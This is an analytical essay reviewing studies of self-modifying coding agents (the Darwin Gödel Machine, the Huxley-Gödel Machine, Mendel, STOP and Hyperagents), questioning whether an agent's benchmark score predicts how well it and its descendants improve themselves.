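| SWE-bench, second half | 55% | 23% |
| Polyglot, whole run | 75% | 23% |

The two versions started level on SWE-bench, and the later gap came more from the fixed modifier getting worse than from the self-modifying agents getting better. Across both benchmarks, the fixed modifier's odds of producing a working child were about 60% lower when the parent scored 10 points higher. Parents that modified themselves showed no such decline.

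Coupling is a natural explanation. Overwriting whole files becomes riskier as the agents' code grows, and the later agents' more precise tools should help with both benchmark tasks and self-modification.

But a parent also has the advantage of editing the same tools and prompts it is using, so it may avoid errors that another agent would make, without being any better at modifying agents in general. A third possibility is that the agents' code may have become easier to edit safely, at least for the agents that run it. This follows from He's comparison with the evolution of mutational robustness, in which a population comes to consist of variants that mutations rarely break.

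The Polyglot run makes general coding skill a less convincing explanation. Its best scaffold made the modifier's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only slightly better at coding, yet self-modification produced working children more than three times as often as the fixed modifier did. That difference could instead come from a close fit between the modifier and the code it edits, or from a tool that matters more for modifying agents than for solving benchmark tasks.

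Producing more working child agents can raise the final score even if modifications have no effect on average. He simulated each SWE-bench search 2,000 times, using the run's measured share of working child agents and the DGM's rules for choosing parents. The simulated modifications were as likely to help as to harm, and their average effect was zero. The median best score was 51% for the DGM and 44% for the fixed modifier, close to the observed 50% and 39%. The middle 90% of simulated runs ranged from 37% to 65% for the DGM and from 31% to 59% for the fixed modifier, so single runs could easily have finished in the opposite order.

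Because He took the settings from the same runs that the simulation reproduces, the match shows only that this mechanism is sufficient to produce the results. Another result from the logs is consistent with the mechanism, though. Across 145 modifications in six runs, the child solved the failed task that had prompted the change in 12 cases, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The modifications may still have been useful, since the prompt to o1 asks for general improvements, but there is no sign that the diagnosis made them more likely to fix the failures it examined.

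If the advantage does lie in producing more child agents that work, it cannot compound for long. When 43% of attempts already succeed, raising the success rate to 100% would produce only about 2.3 times as many working agents.

### Choosing a different parent

The version without an archive always modifies the latest working agent, even when that agent scores worse than its parent. It reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and never improved on its starting score on Polyglot. Agents modify themselves in both this version and the full DGM, but only the full DGM can return to a better agent after a bad change. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't test whether better coding makes an agent better at improving itself. The run without an archive doesn't test this on its own either, because coding scores hardly rose and it produced no much better coders whose modifications could be compared with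 those of weaker ones.

The result does show that self-modification achieved little without selection. By He's estimate, the run is hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about half a point per working modification.

The greedy version always builds on the top scorer, as SICA does with its utility. It scored almost the same as the fixed modifier on both benchmarks. By these single scores, always choosing the top scorer lowered the DGM's performance about as much as removing self-modification. If the score precisely predicted which agent would make the best next modification, the greedy version should have done better than a search that often picks lower scorers.

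The ancestry of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent supports the same conclusion. Two of its ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. Either drop may have been partly noise, in which case the score was an inaccurate measure of the agent's coding skill. If a drop was real, the score correctly reflected worse coding but did not predict how well the agent's descendants could do. Even then, the weaker agent was not necessarily better at modifying itself, since its code may have contained a feature that helped after further changes. Either way, a rule that rejected every child scoring below its parent would have discarded both ancestors.

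## Do high-scoring agents have better descendants?

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, but a single line of descent can't show how common this is. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues compared agents' benchmark scores with those of their later descendants across whole family trees and found only a weak relation. They call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch", where metaproductivity means an agent's potential for further self-improvement. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore chooses which agents to use as parents by how well their descendants perform.

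### From single agents to clades

At each step, a search of this kind either modifies an agent or tests one, and when its budget runs out it returns a single agent. Let U(a) be the share of benchmark tasks that agent a solves on average. The global metaproductivity (GMP) of an agent is the value of choosing it as the next parent:

GMP(a) = expected U of the agent returned at the end, if the search modifies a now and then follows its usual rules

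In reinforcement learning this is called a Q-value, the expected result of taking one action now and following a fixed policy afterwards. It includes the benefit of changes that raise no score at first but make later changes better. It also includes effects on the rest of the tree, which makes it hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore define a narrower quantity, clade-metaproductivity (CMP), which covers only a and its descendants:

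CMP(a) = expected U of the best agent in a's clade at the end, under the same conditions

CMP is a sensible target for a search, but it doesn't measure self-modification skill. An agent belongs to its own clade, so an excellent coder that cannot improve anything still has a CMP at least as high as its own score. CMP also depends on the search, because a clade that receives more of the budget has more chances to produce a good descendant.

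### What Theorem 1 proves

According to Theorem 1 in the HGM paper, a machine with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under assumptions that considerably simplify his original setup. Under these assumptions, only the final agent's performance on the tasks counts, whereas Schmidhuber's machine collects reward throughout a single life. Every test can be repeated under the same conditions. The budget is finite and known, each self-modification uses one unit of it, and searching for proofs uses none. The machine also has access to the utility function, so it doesn't need to run any tests.

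In this setting the machine works with only two agents at a time, a parent and its new child. It can accept the child as the next parent, or reject it and have the same parent produce another. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of its last two agents. It never brings back an agent it has dropped, so the agent it finally returns must belong to the clade of the one it keeps now. The expected result of keeping an agent is therefore that agent's CMP. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that the best decision is to keep the agent with the higher CMP.

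The theorem's guarantee covers only the true CMP, not an estimate of it. Its main step also does not apply to HGM, which keeps every agent in an archive. After modifying one agent, the search can still return to another, so the expected result of a choice is its GMP, which can differ from its CMP.

### How HGM picks a parent

HGM estimates an agent's CMP by pooling all the test results in its clade:

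estimated CMP(a) = successes in a's clade / (successes + failures in a's clade)

Suppose agent X has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children have solved 3 of 10 and 2 of 10. Agent Y has solved 9 of 20, and its children have solved 7 of 10 and 8 of 10. X has the higher score, 60% against 45%. But Y's clade has the higher estimate, with 24 successes in 40 tests (60%) against 17 in 40 (42.5%) for X's.

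HGM does not simply take the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. The numbers come from a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the evidence grows:

draw(a) ~ Beta(τ × (1 + clade successes), τ × (1 + clade failures))

If X and Y were the only candidates, HGM would choose X about 6% of the time at the start of a run, even though X's clade is less promising. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, so HGM chooses less promising clades less often towards the end.

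HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time, choosing the agent by a similar draw based on each agent's own results. High scorers therefore get more tests and count for more in their clade's average. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, there are about 55 agents, averaging fewer than 15 tests each.

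### Scores and later descendants

To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues took finished search trees from SICA, the DGM and HGM. For each agent in a tree, they recorded the best score among its descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then correlated that score with the criterion each method uses to judge a parent. For SICA and the DGM, they took this criterion to be the agent's own benchmark score. They used trees from two benchmarks, Polyglot and SWE-Verified-60, which consists of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

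| Criterion | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM: agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM: results pooled across the clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures count each agent in proportion to the number of tests behind its prediction. All the correlations are positive, so high scorers tended to have better descendants, but the relation was loose. In the weighted figures for SWE-Verified-60, an agent's own score accounts for about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score in the DGM's tree and about 20% in SICA's.

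HGM's estimate includes the results it is meant to predict, so correlating the two directly would be circular. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant before calculating the correlation. If that descendant came from the agent's second child, for example, the estimate used only the other children and their descendants.

Removing the branch with the best agent stops any result from predicting itself, but the prediction and the target are still not independent, because nothing in the other branches can score higher than that agent. If every parent had two children with no descendants of their own, the higher-scoring child would be the target and the other would be the prediction. Even if the children's scores were drawn independently from the same uniform range, the prediction and the target would have a correlation of 0.5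 across many parents. Some of HGM's advantage in the table probably comes from this effect. The removal also leaves no data for agents with only one child, so HGM's figures can cover only agents with at least two.

The table also compares the criteria on different agents. The rows for SICA and the DGM use the same predictor but differ because they come from different trees. SICA tests each agent on all 60 tasks in SWE-Verified-60, and it broke down after 360 tests because its prompts had outgrown the model's context window. Its tree must therefore have had only six agents, at most five of which had descendants. Wang and colleagues give no intervals, but with five data points, a 95% interval around SICA's correlation of 0.444 runs from about −0.7 to 0.95.

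Some features of the method make the link between score and descendants look weaker than it is. Every ancestor of the top agent has the best descendant in the tree, including the starting agent, which solved only 40% of SWE-Verified-60. Early agents therefore combine low scores with excellent descendants because they came first, even if better coders do make better changes. Noise also weakens the apparent link, because the formula for the best descendant sets no minimum number of tests, so an agent that solves its first few tasks counts as perfect. In HGM's parallel runs, many agents solved all of their first ten tasks because easy tasks finish sooner, and their accuracy then dropped quickly.

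### Children inherit their parent's code

Because of this inheritance, the highest-scoring agents would have the highest-scoring descendants even if no modification had any effect. So even a precise correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' scores would not measure coupling.

Suppose agent A scores 50% and each generation of its descendants adds 2 points, while agent B scores 40% and each generation adds 5. B's line is much better at self-modification, but it starts from worse code.

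| Generation | Score in A's line | Score in B's line | Average of A's line so far | Average of B's line so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 58 | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| 7 | 64 | 75 | 57 | 57.5 |

B's descendants overtake A's only in the fourth generation. If the search stops after three, A has both the higher score and the best descendant. A researcher comparing the two agents would then see a positive relation between coding and later success, even though A is the worse modifier.

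B's advantage appears later in HGM's pooled estimate because the estimate also includes the early, weak members of B's line. If every agent is tested equally often, B's average doesn't pass A's until the seventh generation. HGM shortens the delay by testing high scorers more often, but its estimate still mixes the quality of the inherited code with the quality of the changes.

This mixture is fine for a search that has to return a good agent. With three generations left, A is the better choice. But the mixture is misleading as evidence about skill, and the positive correlations for SICA and the DGM could arise even if skill at coding and skill at self-modification were unrelated.

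### Subtracting the parent's score creates the opposite bias

An obvious remedy is to subtract the parent's score from the child's and to credit the parent only with the gain. But a measured score contains luck, and the parent's luck enters the gain with a minus sign:

measured gain = true gain + child's luck − parent's luck

If an agent can solve half of all tasks, its score on a test of 60 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Suppose two such agents score 56.5% and 43.5% by chance, and each produces an exact copy of itself. The copies score 50% on average, so the first agent seems to have lost 6.5 points and the second to have gained 6.5, although neither changed anything. This effect is called regression to the mean.

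The bias can be large. If agents' true scores vary about as much as the luck does, and true gains are unrelated to scores, the child of an agent that scores ten points higher will appear to gain five points less. The bias is smaller when the parent and child do the same tasks, because an easy or hard set of tasks then affects both scores equally. The much lower noise estimate from He for the DGM's SWE-bench run applies to this case. Retesting the parent and calculating the gain from the new score removes the bias, because the new score doesn't share the luck that made the parent stand out.

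High-scoring agents also have less room to improve. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks can gain at most ten percentage points, and the tasks it still fails are probably the hardest or have faulty tests. If two modifiers each fix a tenth of the remaining failures, the one that starts at 50% gains five points and the one that starts at 90% gains only one.

Both biases affect a direct test of whether the highest-scoring agents have the descendants that improve most. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, formed four pools of four evolved agents each, two for coding tasks in a terminal and two for customer-service tasks in banking. They used one fixed procedure to make three new versions of every agent, and compared the new versions' average test score with the original's. The highest scorer did not yield the largest gain in any of the four pools. That would happen 32%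 of the time if every agent in a pool were equally likely to yield the largest gain, and regression to the mean and score ceilings make it even more likely.

They also checked how often the selection rules of three existing methods, which rely mostly on scores, would pick the agent with the largest gain. A random choice would pick it 25% of the time. The rules picked it 59.5% and 55.7% of the time in the two coding pools, but only 17.5% and 8.8% of the time in the two banking pools. Each percentage depends on a single "best" agent, identified from three new versions, so the difference between coding and banking could be chance. Because the same procedure made all the changes, these results show how much room for improvement an agent's code offered, not how well the agent itself would have modified code.

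The measure improvement@k (imp@k) avoids the inheritance problem by recording how much a given modifier improves a fixed starting agent within k new versions.

### Does choosing by clade find better agents?

If descendants' results are a better guide than an agent's own score, HGM should find better agents. Wang and colleagues gave each method up to 800 tests, the same starting agent and the same pair of models.

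| Method | SWE-Verified-60 | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM came first on both benchmarks and used the least computing time, partly because it runs many steps in parallel. But it beat the DGM by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-Verified-60 and, judging by the reported percentages, apparently by two out of 59 on Polyglot. The paper reports one score per method, without error bars. If the two final scores on SWE-Verified-60 are treated as independent, the 3.4-point difference has a standard error of about nine points. HGM also tests agents differently from the DGM and drops unpromising ones sooner, so even a statistically clear lead would not show that its choice of parents caused the improvement.

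Later systems differ in whether they use CMP. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which uses CMP to choose among its agents. Zhang and colleagues' HyperAgents, which appeared five months after HGM, still chooses parents by score and number of working children, and favors agents that score above the current leaders' average.

Giving a parent credit for its children can also backfire. In *Organon* (2026), an agent that searches for better programs can rewrite its own selection rules. In one run, it rated each program by its own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. The agent then found that this rule had ranked a parent with a result of 1.13× above a candidate with 2.85×, and had led to the two worst results in the batch. It cut the weight of this credit to 5%. These programs do not modify themselves, so a child's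 high score gave little information about its parent beyond the code they shared.

### The same choice of parents with better evidence

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, selects agents by HGM's clade rule but changes what the modifier sees. HGM shows it one failed attempt at one task, while MGM can show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. The first comparison helps to separate a recurring weakness from an accident. In the second, if only one agent solved the task, MGM modifies the one that failed, using the successful attempt as an example. When all the options are available, MGM uses one of these comparisons nine times out of ten.

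HGM and MGM both ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 200 tests and 24 new agents. On SWE-Verified-60, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and MGM raised it to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM raised it to 93.2%. MGM's Polyglot agent later solved 210 of the full benchmark's 225 tasks, so its high score was not due to the choice of subset. The 15-point gap on Polyglot is larger than any gap between the methods of choosing parents in the HGM experiments, which suggests that the evidence given to a modifier may matter more than the choice of parent.

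The size of the difference is uncertain because cost limited the number of independent runs, as the paper acknowledges. Without the comparisons between two agents, MGM scored 74.6%, slightly below HGM, even though its modifier still had more evidence than HGM's. The choice of a final agent also rested on few tests. HGM's final agent had solved 71% of its 14 tasks during the search, while another agent in the same tree had solved all five of its tasks, so HGM may have created a better agent than the one it returned.

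Liu and colleagues also use their experiments to argue that coding skill alone does not predict self-improvement. They repeated the SWE-bench runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for coding. Its score rose from 33.3% to only 40.0% with HGM and 41.7% with MGM. They attribute this to weaker general reasoning, which a modifier needs in order to work out why an agent failed. (For Qwen3.6's final score with MGM, the text of this discussion gives 61.7%, while the table gives 78.3%.)

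The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate coding from reasoning, because the coding specialist was also the weaker coder by two measures. It solved only about half as many tasks as Qwen3.6 at the start, and the paper reports that Qwen3.6 leads by 21 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. It is also unclear which model was the better modifier. With HGM, the specialist gained four tasks and Qwen3.6 gained three, but Qwen3.6 had fewer left to gain. Its gain was 16% of the tasks it had failed at the start, compared with 10% for the specialist.

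### Judging the edit as well as its parent

All these searches use test results to decide which agents to develop further, a pattern that *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls "evaluate-and-select". Another option is to examine a proposed edit before running it. If a parent's score predicted the quality of its edits well, examining the edits would add little.

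Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested this with a very simple scaffold, a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. Each run began with 96 trial edits, which they scored on 16 tasks. From these they fitted a linear formula that predicts a new agent's score:

predicted score = constant + w × parent's score + (weighted sum of eight features of the edit)

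The features are eight numbers made by randomly compressing a language model's numerical representation of the edit's text, so a person can't interpret them. In each of the next 24 steps, the search generated eight edits, created the agent with the highest prediction and tested it. A second version worked the same way but used only the parent's score. A third chose parents using HGM's random draws.

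Each method ran twelve times in every setting, far more often than in the HGM and MGM studies. The benchmarks were Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. The scores come from tasks not used in the search.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Parent's score only | HGM's draws | Parent's score and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
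| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

In all four settings, the parent's score alone did worse than the score combined with the features of the edit. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the difference was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 5.01. With Claude, it was 1.25 points, with an interval from −0.83 to 3.33, which includes zero. The differences on Polyglot were larger, at 4.8 and 5.4 points, but the paper gives no intervals for them. Assuming the runs are independent, these differences are about 2.7 and 3.7 standard errors.

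The formula's lead over HGM's draws is less certain. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.87 to 4.70. HGM's draws also did better than the parent's score alone in every setting, but that comparison is uneven. All methods had the same total number of tests, and the parent-score version used at least two thirds of them on the trial edits, from which it learned little more than that better parents have better children. It then created only 24 agents, compared with 144 or 176 for the search with HGM's draws. The paper is also inconsistent about whether those draws used results from the whole clade or only from the agent itself, so this may not be a full test of CMP.

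At the first step of each search, the starting agent is the only possible parent, so all eight edits have the same parent score. The version that relies on that score takes the earliest edit, and the resulting agents scored about the same as the starting agent on average. Choosing by the features of the edit gave agents that scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. Edits to the same parent therefore differ in quality, and even a crude summary of their text predicts a little of the difference. On trial edits held back from the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34.

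The parent's score helped predict the child's. But the paper's instruction is a direct request to the language model for a change to the scaffold, so the parent agent seems to have had no part in writing the edit. If so, higher-scoring parents had higher-scoring children only because the children inherited better code.

Predicting the effects of changes has also helped in HyperAgents. According to *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a model that learned to make such predictions raised the average score of new agents on ten preliminary tasks from 17.0% to 29.5% (median over several runs). The share of new agents that solved at least four of the ten tasks rose from 5% to 45%. Some of this improvement may be possible without predictions, because HyperAgents reached 29.25% when it revised every draft once without them, compared with 36.5% when predictions guided the revision.

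## Experiments that swap the agent doing the modifying

In a family tree of agents, an agent's children may perform well because it is good at modifying code or because they inherit good code. Swapping the modifier separates these two causes. Researchers have an evolved modifier and an unevolved one try to improve the same starting agent, then compare the best versions each produces. If both modifiers have the same model, number of attempts and tests, any difference beyond chance comes from their scaffolds.

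Such a comparison shows which agent is the better modifier. It is evidence about whether coding skill and self-improvement are linked only if researchers also know which agent is the better coder, and evidence on that is limited. Researchers have run such swaps in three studies since 2023, but in each case they did not choose the evolved modifier solely for its score on ordinary programming tasks.

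### STOP and the skill of improving programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, scored a modifier by what it produced about a year and a half before the DGM appeared. Their modifier is an "improver", a short program I that takes a piece of code s, a function u that scores such code, and a language model L, and returns a new version of the code. The improver's own score, its meta-utility, is the average score of the programs it returns over a set of tasks:

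meta-utility(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L))

To improve itself, the improver takes its own source code as s and its meta-utility as u. The first improver simply asked GPT-4 for several new versions of the code and kept the one that scored highest.

The DGM scores an agent on the tasks it solves, while STOP scores an improver on the programs it produces by modifying other programs. STOP's score is closer to a measure of self-modification skill, but the programs are short solutions to algorithmic puzzles, whereas an improver is a longer program that calls a language model. Zelikman and colleagues assume that an improver that is good at improving solutions is more likely to be a good scaffold, and therefore to be good at improving itself. They also warn that a better improver on the tasks "need not be better at optimizing itself".

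Skill at improving improvers is hard even to define, since the definition seems to go in a circle. Their appendix gets around this with a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the program M works on the ordinary tasks and gets its score there. On tails, M works on its own code, and the program that results faces the same coin:

value(M) = task score of M, with probability λ

value(M) = value(the program M makes of itself), with probability 1 − λ

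With λ = 0.5, half of M's value comes from its own task score, a quarter from the score of the version it writes, an eighth from the version after that, and so on. With λ = 1, only M's own score counts. STOP's experiments correspond to λ = 1, as does any loop that ranks agents only by their benchmark scores.

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, one to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average score on instances the search had not used.

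Zelikman and colleagues compared the original improver with one of the better improvers from four rounds of self-improvement, giving both the same starting programs for five new tasks.

| Task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
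| Satisfying random logic formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links (Maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The evolved improver did better on each of the five tasks, all of them new to it. The paper gives no error bars, so the 1.5-point lead on the assignment task means little, but the other four leads are large. Although the evidence comes from a single hand-picked improver, it shows that rewriting an improver's scaffold can make it much better at modifying programs in general, without changing the model's weights. The table does not show whether the evolved improver would also write better improvers.

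The loop mostly failed with weaker models. Zelikman and colleagues ran it 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only 12% of runs brought an improvement of at least 3%. Average scores fell, though they fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open-weight model, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how a method can work for simple coding tasks but fail for self-improvement. The model sometimes proposed an improver that randomly replaced text in a few lines of the code it was given. Short puzzle solutions often still worked after this, but the improver's longer code did not. Yet Zelikman and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable and its implementations too simple or wrong, which suggests that poor coding held it back.

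With the original improver, however, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the parity task and GPT-4 scored 61%, so a loop that chose its modifier by this score would have chosen GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious programs, such as neural networks that ran out of time while training. GPT-4 was probably still the better programmer. If so, the score measured coding skill poorly, and the better coder was also the better improver. The comparison can't settle whether the two skills go together, because it includes only two models and they differ in many other ways.

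### A program that contains its own modifier

STOP's improver is one short program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole agents. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the benchmark tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent replaces the fixed step in which o1 told the DGM's agents what to improve. The agents cannot change the archive, the tests or the formula for choosing parents.

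The first hyperagent is deliberately minimal. Its task agent makes one call to a model and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor, and a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the codebase. In the experiments outside coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the modifying. The task agents use GPT-4o to review papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to design rewards for robots, and o4-mini to grade mathematics.

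In a hyperagent, the code that does tasks is separate from the meta agent, which does the modifying, so an agent that gets better at reviewing papers has no obvious advantage at editing software. Choosing parents by their task scores can still favour good meta agents, because children inherit both parts. If a meta agent changes in a way that leads it to write better task agents, its descendants score higher and the search picks them more often, so the change spreads. This takes several generations, since the change to the meta agent raises no score by itself. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), which applies a similar scheme to written instructions for agents, distinguishes how well a version does its tasks from the rate at which it produces stronger descendants. It hypothesizes that searches with a fixed modifier stall largely because they ignore that rate.

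### The fixed modifier again, with five runs

The DGM paper compared self-modifying agents with a fixed modifier, but ran the fixed modifier only once per benchmark. For hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times, for 100 iterations each, on paper review and robot rewards together. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In the robot test, it writes a reward function meant to train a four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores with 95% intervals.

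| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

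Hyperagents clearly beat the fixed modifier in both domains. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If that test compared five pairs of runs, it must have been one-sided, and hyperagents must have done better in every pair. That would give p = 1/32, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

It is less clear what the gap means. On paper review, the fixed modifier's median score was 0.0, while flipping a coin for each paper would score about 0.5. This suggests that most of its runs never properly repaired the first agent's faulty answer format in 100 attempts, a very basic failure that probably happened because its one-sentence prompt gave it so little direction. The DGM with hand-written instructions also had a fixed procedure for choosing changes, and its scores did not differ significantly from the hyperagents'. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come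 from having decent instructions, whether evolved or hand-written.

The robot task is a better guide because the first agent sometimes produced a working answer there. The fixed modifier improved performance from 0.060 to 0.213, and the hyperagents improved it by about twice as much.

Another experiment in the paper gives evidence on how much the task score helps in choosing modifiers. When the search picked parents at random, the average score over both domains rose from 0.030 to 0.428 (interval 0.407–0.432). With the usual formula, which favours high scorers with few children, it reached 0.532 (interval 0.384–0.586). The intervals overlap, and the difference was not significant. Random choice gave most of the gain, but with five runs per version, using the score could still have a sizeable benefit.

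Coding was the one domain that suited the DGM's original design, and the hyperagents did not outperform the DGM there. With the same models and the same 80 iterations as the DGM, the hyperagents' median score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 34.0% (interval 30.0% to 38.0%), while the DGM reached 38.0%. On the full benchmark, their median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the DGM reached 30.7%.

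Zhang and colleagues treat this as a success, since nobody had tailored the hyperagents to coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the diagnosis itself and reached roughly the level the DGM had reached with o1's help. But making the modifying step editable brought no visible extra gain. If the agents had been getting steadily better at choosing what to change, we might have expected them to overtake a system whose instructions never changed. The fixed-modifier comparison covers only paper review and robot rewards, so it can't show whether the evolved meta agents helped on Polyglot.

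### Measuring the modifier by itself

A full search lets the modifiers change as it goes, so its final score doesn't measure any one of them. For that, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent M, give it a starting task agent A, and let it make k new versions of A and of A's descendants:

imp@k(M, A) = test score of the best new version − test score of A

They pick the version that scores best on separate validation tasks and then report its test score, so a lucky test result can't affect the choice. All their measurements use k = 50.

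The measurements used a domain that was not part of the earlier runs, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent reads a problem and a proposed solution, then gives the solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of 100 solutions on which it agrees with human experts.

The first meta agent had an imp@50 of 0.0 (interval 0.0 to 0.130). Agents from the customised DGM runs on papers and robots also had an imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.010). Hyperagents from runs on the same two domains had an imp@50 of 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630).

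Comparing the DGM's agents with the hyperagents doesn't isolate the effect of swapping the modifier, because the procedure differed too. The DGM's agents had to follow a fixed instruction step, while the hyperagents could decide for themselves what to change. Even a skilled modifier will do badly if its instructions are unsuitable. Comparing the first hyperagent with the evolved ones is fairer, since they all worked under the same procedure.

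Even there, the evolved hyperagents included their own task agents, so the two sides started from different code. Zhang and colleagues removed this difference by going through each hyperagent's history of changes and undoing either those to its meta agent or those to its task agent. For each of five hyperagents from separate runs, they then gave each combination 50 attempts at the grading task.

| What came from the evolved hyperagent | imp@50 in the five runs, from lowest to highest | Median |
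|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Just the task agent | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Just the meta agent | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Comparing "neither part" with "just the meta agent" is the best-controlled test of a modifier in any of these studies, because only the meta agent differs. The starting task agent, the model, the number of attempts and the tests are the same. All five runs with an evolved meta agent beat all five runs without one. If the meta agents were equally good, this would happen by chance only once in 252 times.

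The evolved task agent alone added little. Its median was 0.100, with an interval from 0 to 0.560 because one run in five did almost as well as the runs with an evolved meta agent. What the hyperagents had learned about reviewing papers and designing robot rewards therefore explains little of their skill at improving a grader.

### What a start from zero can measure

The grading agent also started with a score of zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that picked one of the four grades at random would score about 0.25, and all twenty runs ended either at 0.19 or less or at 0.54 or more. So imp@50 throughout the table mostly measured whether a modifier had produced a working grader. ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people that is mainly one long prompt, scores 0.670 on the same test. Evidently o4-mini could already do most of the grading once the format was fixed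 and it had a reasonable prompt.

Finding such a fault is part of self-modification, and the unevolved meta agent was bad at it. But the evolved meta agents had an unusual advantage, because they came from runs on paper review in which the first agent had the same fault and their ancestors had to overcome it. Some of what they carried over to the new domain may have been a habit of checking the output format. A starting agent that already answered in the right format and scored 30% would have made the test harder and more informative.

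One of the paper's experiments comes close to this. Zhang and colleagues paired an evolved meta agent with ProofAutoGrader and ran the resulting hyperagent for 200 iterations. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. With a starting agent that already worked, the gain was about four points, far less than 63. They didn't repeat the run with an unevolved meta agent, so it is unknown how much of even that gain required evolution.

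The way Zhang and colleagues chose the evolved hyperagents limits what the swap can reveal about coupling. They did not take the highest scorers. From each run they took the agent with the highest growth score, which averages its descendants' gains and discounts distant ones:

growth(a) = average over descendants d of (score of d − score of a) × 0.6^(generations from a to d)

Only agents with at least three descendants qualified. Suppose agent X scores 0.30 and its child, grandchild and great-grandchild score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Agent Y scores 0.60 and its next three generations score 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64. X's growth score is about 0.092 and Y's is about 0.010, so X is selected, even though no agent in X's line outscores Y or any of Y's descendants.

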